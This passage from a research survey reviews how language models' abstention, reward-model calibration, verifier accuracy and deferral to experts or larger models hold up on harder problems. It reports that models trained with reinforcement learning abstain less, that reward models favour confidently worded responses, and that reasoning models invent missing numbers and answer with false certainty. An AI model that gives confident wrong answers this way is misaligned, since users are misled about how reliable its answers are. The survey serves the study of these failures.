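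Training for better reasoning can have a similar effect. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning made four models abstain less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training on reasoning made abstention worse.

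These studies use unanswerable questions to test the effect of later training, but models can also stop abstaining on hard questions that have answers. Gao and colleagues' Llama model rarely abstained on ordinary factual questions, and it stopped doing so when trained with a right-or-wrong reward. A developer who teaches abstention on school arithmetic and then uses that reward on olympiad problems can therefore expect to lose some or all of the habit. Keeping abstention examples in the later stage may prevent much of the loss, as replay did for Shen and colleagues. But the developer would have to check those examples against the current model, because the later stage is meant to teach it to solve problems it used to get wrong.

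## Reward models and verifiers on harder problems

A developer who moves on to olympiad proofs often has no answer key and has to use a reward model to score answers. These scores determine whether the model being trained becomes more likely to hedge, abstain or guess confidently. After deployment, the developer can also use the scores as a confidence signal and withhold low-scoring answers.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) contrasts learned reward models with exact right-or-wrong checks. Apart from grading errors, an exact check is as reliable on hard problems as on easy ones, but a reward model trained mostly on easy problems may not score hard ones reliably.

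### From scores to probabilities

For a reward model trained on pairs of responses, the probability that the first response is the better one is

1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training for a reward model. The gap between two responses' scores gives a predicted probability that people prefer one to the other, and training adjusts the scores to make this probability high for the response people preferred. If a confident guess scores 3 and "I don't know" scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the guess is 88%. The reward model is calibrated at that gap if people prefer the higher-scoring response in about 88% of such pairs.

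Even when perfectly calibrated in this way, the scores can be unreliable for deciding when to abstain. If two answers are both wrong, the clearer one may still get an 88% chance of being preferred. Training also depends only on differences between scores for the same question, so adding 10 to every score for one question would change nothing. A score of 3 may therefore mean a good answer on one question and a bad one on another, which makes a single threshold unreliable. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" in another sense, for the share of a model's responses to the same prompt that a given response beats.

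### Translated and garbled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early test of a reward model outside its training conditions. The model compares two summaries of an English text. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
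| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses hurt the reward model's performance much more than changing the prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also garbled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With lightly garbled responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavily garbled responses, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This better calibration doesn't show that the model's judgments were still useful, because random guessing at 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated.

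These shifts in language and wording show that accuracy and calibration can change separately. They don't test difficulty, so they don't show what happens when the problems get harder.

### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. They treated levels 1 to 3 of the five MATH levels as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and trained both solvers and reward models only on easy problems. The reward models included outcome reward models, which judge a whole solution, and process reward models, which judge each step.

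In the first test, a solver generated many solutions to each problem, and each solution's vote counted in proportion to its reward score. This weighted vote beat an ordinary majority vote, by a wider margin on the hard levels. It helped most in algebra and precalculus, and least in counting and probability.

In the second test, they used the process reward model in reinforcement learning. These are the results for a solver with 7 billion parameters:

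| Training | Right on levels 1–3 | Right on levels 4–5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with their answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with all answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the reward model and only the easy answers | 45.4% | 14.9% |

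The reward model helped more on hard problems than the real answers to those problems did, but the gain was small. Judging from the percentages, the solver got 39 of the 262 hard problems right, up from 32, and gained 41 right answers on the easy ones.

Another run used different training data and a different algorithm, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. Including hard problems without their answers lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%. Adding the answers raised accuracy only to 12.2%, so the reward model was probably not the main cause of the drop.

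Sun and colleagues conclude that models that judge solutions generalise from easy to hard problems better than models that write them. Their evidence is about ranking solutions, but abstention also requires judging whether the top-ranked solution is correct. In their programming experiment, they trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs for harder, interview-level problems. With the larger solver, the chosen program worked on 10.7% of the problems, compared with 3.3% for a single program, so it still failed on about 89% of them.

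For 18.3% of the problems, at least one of the 16 programs was correct. For the other 81.7%, all 16 were wrong, but the procedure still picked one. To abstain on those problems, the system would need a minimum score below which it rejected even the best-scoring program, so scores would have to be comparable across problems.

### Finding mistakes in harder solutions

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions written by language models and had mathematicians mark the first wrong step in each. They then tested process reward models on the same task. One of these had trained on PRM800K, a set of solutions to MATH problems with human marks for every step:

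| Source of problems | Flawed solutions: first error found | Correct solutions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The reward model found far fewer errors on the olympiad problems, but it accepted nearly as many correct solutions. Part of the decline may come from length, since flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, which left more places to look for the error. The mathematicians also found solutions to the harder problems difficult to mark. The first three agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

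Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for another reward model, Skywork-PRM-7B, on GSM8K, where its combined score for flawed and correct solutions was 70.8 out of 100. On OlympiadBench, the score fell to 22.9 with the same threshold and reached only 27.1 with the best possible threshold for that set. Most of the loss therefore came from a weaker signal, and resetting the threshold on a few labelled olympiad problems would not have fixed it.

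The training labels may be part of the cause. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that two common training sets cover only GSM8K and MATH problems. Some developers also label steps automatically, marking a step as good if solutions that continue from it often reach the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues found that a right final answer is a poor guide to whether the steps are correct on hard problems. Among solutions that reached one, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH.

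Later reward models did better. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 82.4 on GSM8K and 66.3 on Omni-MATH, a much smaller drop than Skywork's. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a small reward model trained only on MATH beat Skywork's small model, which scored only about 19 on each of the two olympiad sets.

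Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a still harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Experts marked all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

Pandit and colleagues also used general language models to verify each step. The weaker ones approved nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best of the 29 verifiers, accepted about 94% and caught about 79%. The test differed from ProcessBench in more than difficulty, since stronger models wrote the solutions and the experts counted a poorly justified step as wrong.

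The three solvers judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. Pandit and colleagues find this encouraging, but the standard is low, because a verifier that approved every step would be right as often as the solver.

Verifiers tend to be weakest on hard problems, where an abstaining system needs them most. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a strong correlation across tasks between how often models solve problems and how often they judge solutions correctly. Exceptions include Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on hard problems, more capable verifiers did no better than weaker ones, apparently because they lacked a baseline ability to solve the problems. GPT-5's results suggest that a strong enough model can get past this limit.

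### Overestimated chances of success

Developers often treat a process reward model's score as the probability that a partial solution will end in a right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, checked this by having the solver continue each partial solution many times and counting the right endings. They compared the results with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on MATH and on the harder AIME competition. These are the results for four of their six solvers:

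| Solver | Right on one attempt: MATH | Right on one attempt: AIME | Calibration error: MATH | Calibration error: AIME | Calibration error: AIME, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.4% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 2.7% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 8.9% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 14.1% | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

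For the two strongest solvers in the table, calibration error more than tripled on AIME, and nearly all of the error was overestimation.

Park and colleagues also used the score to decide, before the solver had written anything, how many solutions to sample for each problem. They chose between 1 and 64, aiming for a 99% chance that at least one would be right. The published averages imply 75 solutions in total for the 60 AIME problems. At least 45 problems therefore got only one, so the reward model must have given each of them a success probability of 99% or more.

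A system that abstained whenever this score fell below 95% would have attempted at least three-quarters of the AIME problems. This holds even when Llama-3.2-1B is the solver, because the reward model's input does not identify the solver.

Park and colleagues then retrained the reward model's output layer on success rates from 500 MATH problems. This cut the calibration error on AIME to below 0.10 for all six solvers, without any AIME labels. Rescaling the original scores typically failed on AIME, because it corrects a given score the same way on every problem. The retrained layer could use other information, such as the type of question and the position of the step.

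This is good evidence that better calibration can carry over from easier problems, but the averages make it look stronger than it is. When a solver almost never succeeds, a reward model that always predicts failure has a tiny calibration error. The usual measure also gives more weight to scores that occur often. When Park and colleagues weighted all ranges of scores equally, the error on AIME after retraining was still 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for R1-Qwen. Some of the rarer scores were therefore still far off, probably the high ones that would pass a threshold.

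### Higher scores for confident wording

Leng and colleagues found that reward models also favour high stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. They took pairs of responses in which one was better, and made two copies of each response that differed only in stated confidence, 7 to 10 out of 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was the worse one of its original pair. This may explain why, as they also found, language models state high confidence more often after training with reward models.

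They tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to score preferred responses higher when they state high confidence, and rejected responses higher when they state low confidence. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. If *s* is the score of the response without its confidence line, *m* the running average of such scores and *c* the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

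*s* + 2(*s* − *m*)(*c* − 0.5)

If the average score is 0, a response that scores 1 receives a reward of 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. For a response that scores −1, the rewards are −1.8 and −0.2. Stating high confidence therefore increases the reward only when the response scores above average.

Both remedies improved calibration. On GSM8K, the first reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither remedy needs an answer key, which makes them convenient for hard problems but also risky. If both responses in a pair are wrong, the first remedy still trains the reward model to favour high confidence in the preferred one. With the second, a fluent wrong answer that scores above average gets a higher reward if it expresses certainty.

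Some later work rewards abstention, but only on questions that lack an answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes training pairs that rank abstaining above answering when the supplied legal text does not contain the answer. When the text contains it, even a wrong answer ranks above abstaining, because the ranking rule puts attempting an answer ahead of correctness. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), GPT-4o sorts responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the reward penalises abstaining on any well-defined question. Either scheme would discourage a model from abstaining on an olympiad problem it can't solve.

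### When overrating wrong answers reverses the preference for abstaining

A reward model that overrates wrong answers may do no visible harm until accuracy falls. Suppose a right answer should score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. By Chow's rule, answering is then worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The arithmetic experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) have the same break-even point. If the reward model instead gives every confident wrong answer −1, the break-even accuracy falls to 50%.

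| Accuracy | Average score for answering, correct rewards | Average score for answering, overrated | Higher-scoring choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.8 | Answering, in both cases |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0.2 | Abstaining becomes answering |
| 10% | −2.6 | −0.8 | Abstaining, in both cases |

The preference for abstaining reverses once accuracy falls below 75%, and returns below 50%. A developer who tested the reward model on school problems with 90% accuracy would see no change in which choice scores higher. In general, with a penalty *L* and an overrating *d* smaller than *L*, the preference reverses between accuracies of

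(*L* − *d*)/(1 + *L* − *d*) and *L*/(1 + *L*)

If *d* is at least as large as *L*, a wrong answer scores at least as well as an abstention, so answering has the higher expected score whenever accuracy is above zero.

A verifier can easily overrate wrong answers by 2 points. If it accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones, wrong answers score −1 on average instead of −3. If it catches a quarter of the wrong answers or fewer, their average score is at least 0, and training never favours abstention. GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of the wrong steps in the tests by Pandit and colleagues, although a solution with several wrong steps gives a verifier several chances to catch one. Verifiers also tend to miss more mistakes on harder problems, so it is optimistic to assume that the overrating stays fixed.

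### Verifiers that can abstain

A verifier can also decline to give a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) treats such a verifier as a selective predictor with its own coverage and error rate. The system could then withhold an answer because the verifier either rejects it or abstains.

*Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as verifiers that could label a claim true or false, or abstain. When the models relied on their own knowledge, they rarely abstained and were about as accurate as when they could not abstain. When they had structured evidence to check against, they abstained much more often, and their remaining verdicts were more accurate. The comparison did not vary difficulty, but a verifier for an olympiad proof often has only the problem and the proposed solution, which is closer to the case where the models rarely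 abstained.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold cannot increase the error rate among the remaining verdicts if less confident verdicts are wrong at least as often as more confident ones. A verifier could meet this condition on olympiad problems and still approve far too many wrong proofs if its threshold was chosen on school arithmetic.

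## Handing hard questions to a person or a stronger model

Whether a model should defer a question depends on how likely it is to answer correctly, how likely the helper (a person or a larger model) is to answer correctly, and how much it costs to ask the helper.

### The cost of answering and the cost of asking

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this choice into a training objective. Their system has a classifier, which answers questions, and a rejector, which sends each question to the classifier or the expert. Each wrong answer from either one can be given a loss of 1, and deferring can add a penalty for asking the expert. Training looks for the classifier and rejector with the lowest average loss.

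Suppose the model has a chance *p* of being right on a question, the helper has a chance *q*, and the fee is *c*. Answering costs 1 − *p* on average and deferring costs 1 − *q* + *c*, so the system should defer when

*q* − *p* > *c*

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, a helper is right 85% of the time, each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and deferring to the helper adds a penalty of 0.10. The expected loss is 0.40 if the model answers and 0.25 if it defers, so the system should defer. If the penalty rose above 0.25, the model should answer.

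Chow's rule is the special case in which declining a question always carries the same penalty. A fixed penalty of 0.25 gives a confidence threshold of 75%. But in deferral the penalty depends on the helper's accuracy, so the right threshold can differ between questions.

### Learning from the helper's past answers

Mozannar and Sontag learn such a rule from a set of questions with both the right answers and the expert's answers. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible outputs. On each training question, the loss rewards the classifier for giving probability to the right answer and, if the expert was right, to "defer" as well.

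In the example with no fee, a perfectly trained classifier would give "defer" a probability of 0.85/1.85, or 46%, and its own best answer 0.60/1.85, or 32%, so it would defer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the optimal rule if the classifier is flexible enough. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that when the classifier is less flexible, minimising the loss may miss a perfect combination of classifier and rejector even if one exists.

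Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier together with the rule that decides when to defer to an expert, so that a small classifier can specialise. If the expert handles long problems well, the classifier can concentrate on short ones instead of learning both kinds badly. But if the questions change and the expert starts failing on long problems, the classifier can't take over, because it never learned to solve them. The optimality proof covers only questions from the same source as the training set.

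### When the helper gets worse too

Harder questions can reduce the helper's accuracy as well as the model's, even if the helper is a human expert. The table extends the example, again with a fee of 0.10:

| Questions | Model right | Helper right | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 0.10 | 0.13 | Answer |
| Moderate | 60% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.25 | Defer |
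| Hard, helper still strong | 30% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Defer |
| Hard, helper weak too | 30% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.75 | Answer |

Suppose a developer fits the rule on moderate questions and assumes that the helper is right 85% of the time at every difficulty. The system will defer whenever its confidence is below 75%. On the hardest questions, it will incur the fee every time for a helper who is barely better than the model. This would happen even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated, because the mistake is about the helper's accuracy. If the system could also abstain at a cost of 0.50, abstaining would be better than either choice in the last row.

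Deferring the hardest questions to a stronger model can give lower accuracy than deferring the same number at random. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The small model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, and the large model gets 98% and 12%. Sending all the hard questions to the large model gives an overall accuracy of 51%. Sending a random half of all the questions gives 52.5%, because the large model improves accuracy by 8 percentage points on easy questions and only 2 on hard ones.

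*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) proves a general formula for this comparison. Deferral beats random selection only if the small model's error rate rises more on the deferred questions than the large model's does. In the example, the small model's error rate rises 40 percentage points, from 50% on all questions to 90% on the deferred ones. The large model's rises 43 points, from 45% to 88%, so deferral does not beat random selection.

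A helper's accuracy can change for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as fatigue. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou (2026) gives the deferral rule a record of the helper's recent successes and failures, and reports better decisions than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The tests varied the helper's reliability over time, not the difficulty of the questions. The same method might detect a helper who fails on harder questions, but someone would first have to identify the helper's wrong answers.

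### Agents that ask a mentor for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested help-seeking in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor and chose the next move whenever the first agent asked for help.

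The researchers used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move and set thresholds for them using the training levels. Help improved the agent's results, but the agent usually asked for it only after passing the coin and reaching the right-hand wall. A threshold that would have triggered a request on 20% of steps in the training levels also triggered one on about 20% of steps in the new levels, so the agent was hardly more uncertain there by this measure.

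Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five measures. When it used the agent's internal representation of the screen, an anomaly detector, which looks for observations unlike those in training, did about as well as random asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because some came early, before the agent had made a mistake.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ideal rule directly on the test levels, with the mentor available. It did far better than every other method and also better than the mentor playing alone. The version that saw the raw screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The original agent's internal representation apparently did not encode the coin, so no threshold on that representation could have reproduced this behaviour. The experiment changed the coin's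 position but not the difficulty of reaching it, so it is evidence only about unfamiliar settings.

### From easy levels to hard ones

The same group followed this with a broader test that includes difficulty. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, used 19 environments of three kinds:

| Environments | Training | Test | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
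| MiniGrid (3 navigation puzzles) | Small grids or gaps | Larger grids or gaps | Mainly difficulty |
| Procgen (11 video games) | Easy levels | Hard levels | Difficulty, plus new terrain and random events |
| CLIPort (5 robot-arm tasks) | Familiar objects | New shapes and colours | Setting only |

At each step, a rule decides whether the agent, called the novice, or an expert controls the next move. The novice has mastered the training tasks, and the rule has no access to the expert or the test tasks during training. The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert controls and combines results over six penalty sizes. At the largest penalty, leaving everything to the expert scores about zero.

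Danesh and colleagues had to choose a threshold without seeing a test level, so they imitated the test:

1. They made a weakened novice by giving it less training.
2. They put it on the training tasks, with the fully trained novice in the expert's role.
3. They tried different thresholds and kept the one that gave the best score.

They compared 23 methods, including thresholds on the novice's confidence, anomaly detectors and random requests. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and random requests again beat more elaborate methods in several. In five environments, the best method was a rule that needed no fitting, such as always asking for help or tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to ask. Confidence thresholds did significantly better than anomaly detectors in ten environments.

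The ideal rule, which trained on the test tasks with the expert, usually did much better than the ordinary methods. Ordinary methods came close to it only in two of the navigation puzzles and the video game Climber, all of which tested the move from easy to hard. In the robot tasks, which tested a change of objects, no ordinary method came close to even the weakest version of the ideal rule. On one packing task the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the weakest ideal rule scored 0.83, and on the other four tasks the ideal rule scored at least 21% to 40% higher. An increase in difficulty was thus sometimes less of a problem than a change of objects, though the ordinary methods also fell well short on many of the harder video games.

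Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause of the shortfall. Choosing the threshold with full access to the test conditions barely improved the results in most environments, but replacing the simple threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks gave large improvements in ten environments. The main weakness was therefore the kind of rule, not where the threshold was set. In the tests on mathematics problems, by contrast, moving the threshold brought confident errors back down.

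The comparison probably makes thresholds look easier to transfer than they are. Imitating the test required estimating how badly the novice would do on the real test tasks. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they could not make a suitable weakened novice, and they had seen their method work poorly in many of those.

The experts also remained strong throughout. In the navigation puzzles and video games, they had trained on the hard levels, and in the robot tasks they followed hand-written rules with access to the solution. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can recognise its own limits, but not whether it can recognise the limits of the expert.

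Theoretical guarantees for help-seeking agents also depend on the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) discusses a 2019 result by Kosoy that requires the mentor to take only safe actions, and sometimes the best one, for the agent to do as well as possible in the long run. A mentor who makes dangerous mistakes on hard tasks would not meet the safety condition.

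Language models can also fail to ask for missing information. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The agents succeeded on 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. Because the tasks were within the agents' ability, this does not show whether an agent would ask for help with a fully specified task that was too hard for it.

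### Passing questions to a larger model

Developers use two main designs to divide questions between language models. In a cascade, a small model tries every question first, and the system then decides whether to pass the question to a larger model. A router chooses a model for each question before any model answers. Both designs save money if the small model can handle enough of the questions.

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, argue that a larger model helps most on questions of medium difficulty. The small model already solves the easy ones, and both models fail on the hardest. A signal that only predicts the small model's mistakes therefore cannot show whether the large model would do better. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a translation system that instead predicts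 how much the large model would improve on the small one.

The evidence for a peak at medium difficulty is weaker than the argument for it. On GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. This measure was no better than chance at predicting which questions the large model would rescue (AUROC 0.52). We might expect that result if the benefit rises and then falls with difficulty, but a version of the score that allowed for such a peak did no better (0.50). The number of steps may be a poor measure of how hard a question is for these models.

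The confidence signal came from grouping ten of the small model's answers by meaning and treating more disagreement as more uncertainty. The signal predicted the small model's mistakes well on GSM8K (AUROC 0.87), and using it to choose which questions to pass on improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points over a random choice. It also seemed to work on invented arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted digits and operations did just as well. Passing questions on was the wrong remedy on PopQA because both models lacked the necessary facts.

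Generating the ten answers also costs money on every question. If the system hands 30% of questions to the large model, it saves money over always using that model only when one large-model answer costs more than 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14, small-model answers. The large model in the GSM8K test was only about 12 times the size of the small one. On harder questions, the system would hand over a larger share, so the large model would have to be even more expensive relative to the small one for the system to save money.

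*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) compares two models on programming tasks. The smaller model solved 81% as many easy tasks as the larger one, but only 53% as many medium tasks. If most tasks were hard, the smaller model would fail most of them, and a cascade that tries it first would cost more than going straight to the larger model.

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) tested a cascade on AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents complete by operating apps, sorted by hand into three difficulty levels. The cascade passed work to a stronger "teacher" model when the smaller model's answers disagreed, and it succeeded on 91%, 70% and 43% of tasks from the easiest level to the hardest. Sending every task at the hardest level to the teacher raised overall success from 66% to 78%, but also raised the cost from 29% to 71% of what it would cost to use the teacher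 for everything. These figures imply that the teacher could solve roughly two-thirds or more of the hardest tasks, so relying on disagreement meant that the smaller model failed many tasks the teacher would have solved.

These results compare difficulty levels within one benchmark, so they don't test whether a rule fitted on easy tasks works on hard ones. *SCOPE* (2026) tested this directly with a model that judges other models' answers. It set the model's confidence threshold to target a 10% error rate on an easier benchmark, and the error rate reached 20% on harder ones.

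### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

More often, researchers test routers on new subjects or tasks. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), three routers faced programming problems (MBPP), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and HotpotQA, none of which had appeared in their training. The scores for two of them were:

| Method | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
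| Always the smallest model | 34.4 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 29.1 |
| Always the largest model | 68.6 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 64.5 |
| RouterDC | 39.1 | 69.6 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| GraphRouter | 64.3 | 70.9 | 22.2 | 52.5 |

On HotpotQA, both routers did worse than always using the smallest model. The paper's own router, BARP, did much better, with an average of 66.1 and the best score on HotpotQA. HotpotQA was the hardest of the three tasks for the largest model, but it was also a different kind of task from the other two, so difficulty alone may not explain the failures.

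*SeLMRoute* (2026) found that its router became less accurate on a dataset withheld from training, and that withholding a whole subject area made the task harder still. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router did better on unfamiliar questions than always using the best single model when cost did not matter. To do better, a router would have to recognise the questions that the best model gets wrong and a generally weaker one gets right. Both papers tested a change in setting, as did *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), which used corrupted inputs and describes the reliability of confidence-based routing under such changes as largely unexplored.

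A model can also be useful in a cascade because it is good at recognising its own mistakes. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* found that Llama 3.1 405B made an especially good first model because it was better at checking its answers, even though the answers themselves were not particularly strong. A developer who chose the first model by accuracy alone could overlook it.

### Deferring to clinicians

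Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert may have information the model never sees. A doctor who has examined the patient, for example, may find a case easy even if the scan is ambiguous. A case can therefore be hard for the model but not for the helper, which strengthens the argument for deferral. Their own chest X-ray tests used simulated experts, so they do not show how real radiologists' accuracy changes on harder scans.

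Hospitals can also return scans to clinicians when the images look unlike the model's training data. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, a review of diagnostic imaging, describes this as manageable on the expectation that only a small share of cases will need manual review. After a large shift, that share could grow until the clinicians could not keep up. In the cost formula, the fee for each deferral would rise with the number of deferred cases, and a rule with a fixed fee does not account for that increase.

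The scores that decide which patients get attention can also fail in a new hospital. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At a large academic hospital, its AUROC was only 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays yet missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so clinicians who reviewed only flagged patients would miss most sepsis cases and spend much of their time on patients without it. The study tested the model in a new hospital rather than on harder cases, and it measured the model's warnings, not a rule for deferring to clinicians.

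## What released models do on hard questions

Developers rarely publish the data they use to teach abstention, so outsiders can't tell whether a released model learned the habit from easy questions, hard ones or a mix. Tests of released models can show whether abstention rises with difficulty, but not why. If a model declines few olympiad problems, its training may have lacked hard examples, or later training may have removed the habit, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

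### Avoidance and difficulty in 2024

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues examined OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and the fully open BLOOM family. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, the models did not avoid questions more often as the questions got harder, although people tend to. Recent models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer than to avoid a task they were unsure of.

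The study used difficulty as people perceive it, which often correlates only weakly with model errors. Here, though, the models were less accurate on the tasks that people consider difficult, so a model that abstained when it was likely to be wrong should have abstained more on them. The models also made mistakes on simple tasks, and the newest ones had improved mainly on hard tasks. Users therefore had no level of difficulty at which they could safely trust every answer.

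People in the study could recognise a hard task but still often accepted wrong answers to it, even when they had the option of saying they weren't sure.

The same problems appeared in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were new at the time. The study is good evidence that the failure was widespread in 2024, but developers have since replaced all these models, so we can infer little from it about current ones.

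### AbstentionBench

A year later, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Ten of the models were finished products or open releases, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The researchers included the other ten mainly to show the effects of particular stages of training.

The researchers began with 82 existing datasets and kept the 17 in which at least some questions call for abstention. They added three of their own by shortening questions from GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematics parts of MMLU. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response was an abstention, and it matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

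Recall varied far more between datasets than between models. Models had nearly perfect recall on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but some declined almost no questions on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall.

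Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. On the shortened GSM8K problems, more accurate models tended to abstain better. On questions about events after a model's training data ended, more accurate models tended to abstain worse.

Nearly all the questions on which AbstentionBench rewards abstaining have no definite answer, so a model could score perfectly and still attempt every olympiad problem. These results therefore don't rule out that larger models are better at recognising their own mistakes on hard questions. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of whether they were right.

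### Abstention after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training targets.

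The training did help s1.1 answer more of the solvable questions correctly than the original Qwen model. But when a problem lacked a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up and gave a definite answer.

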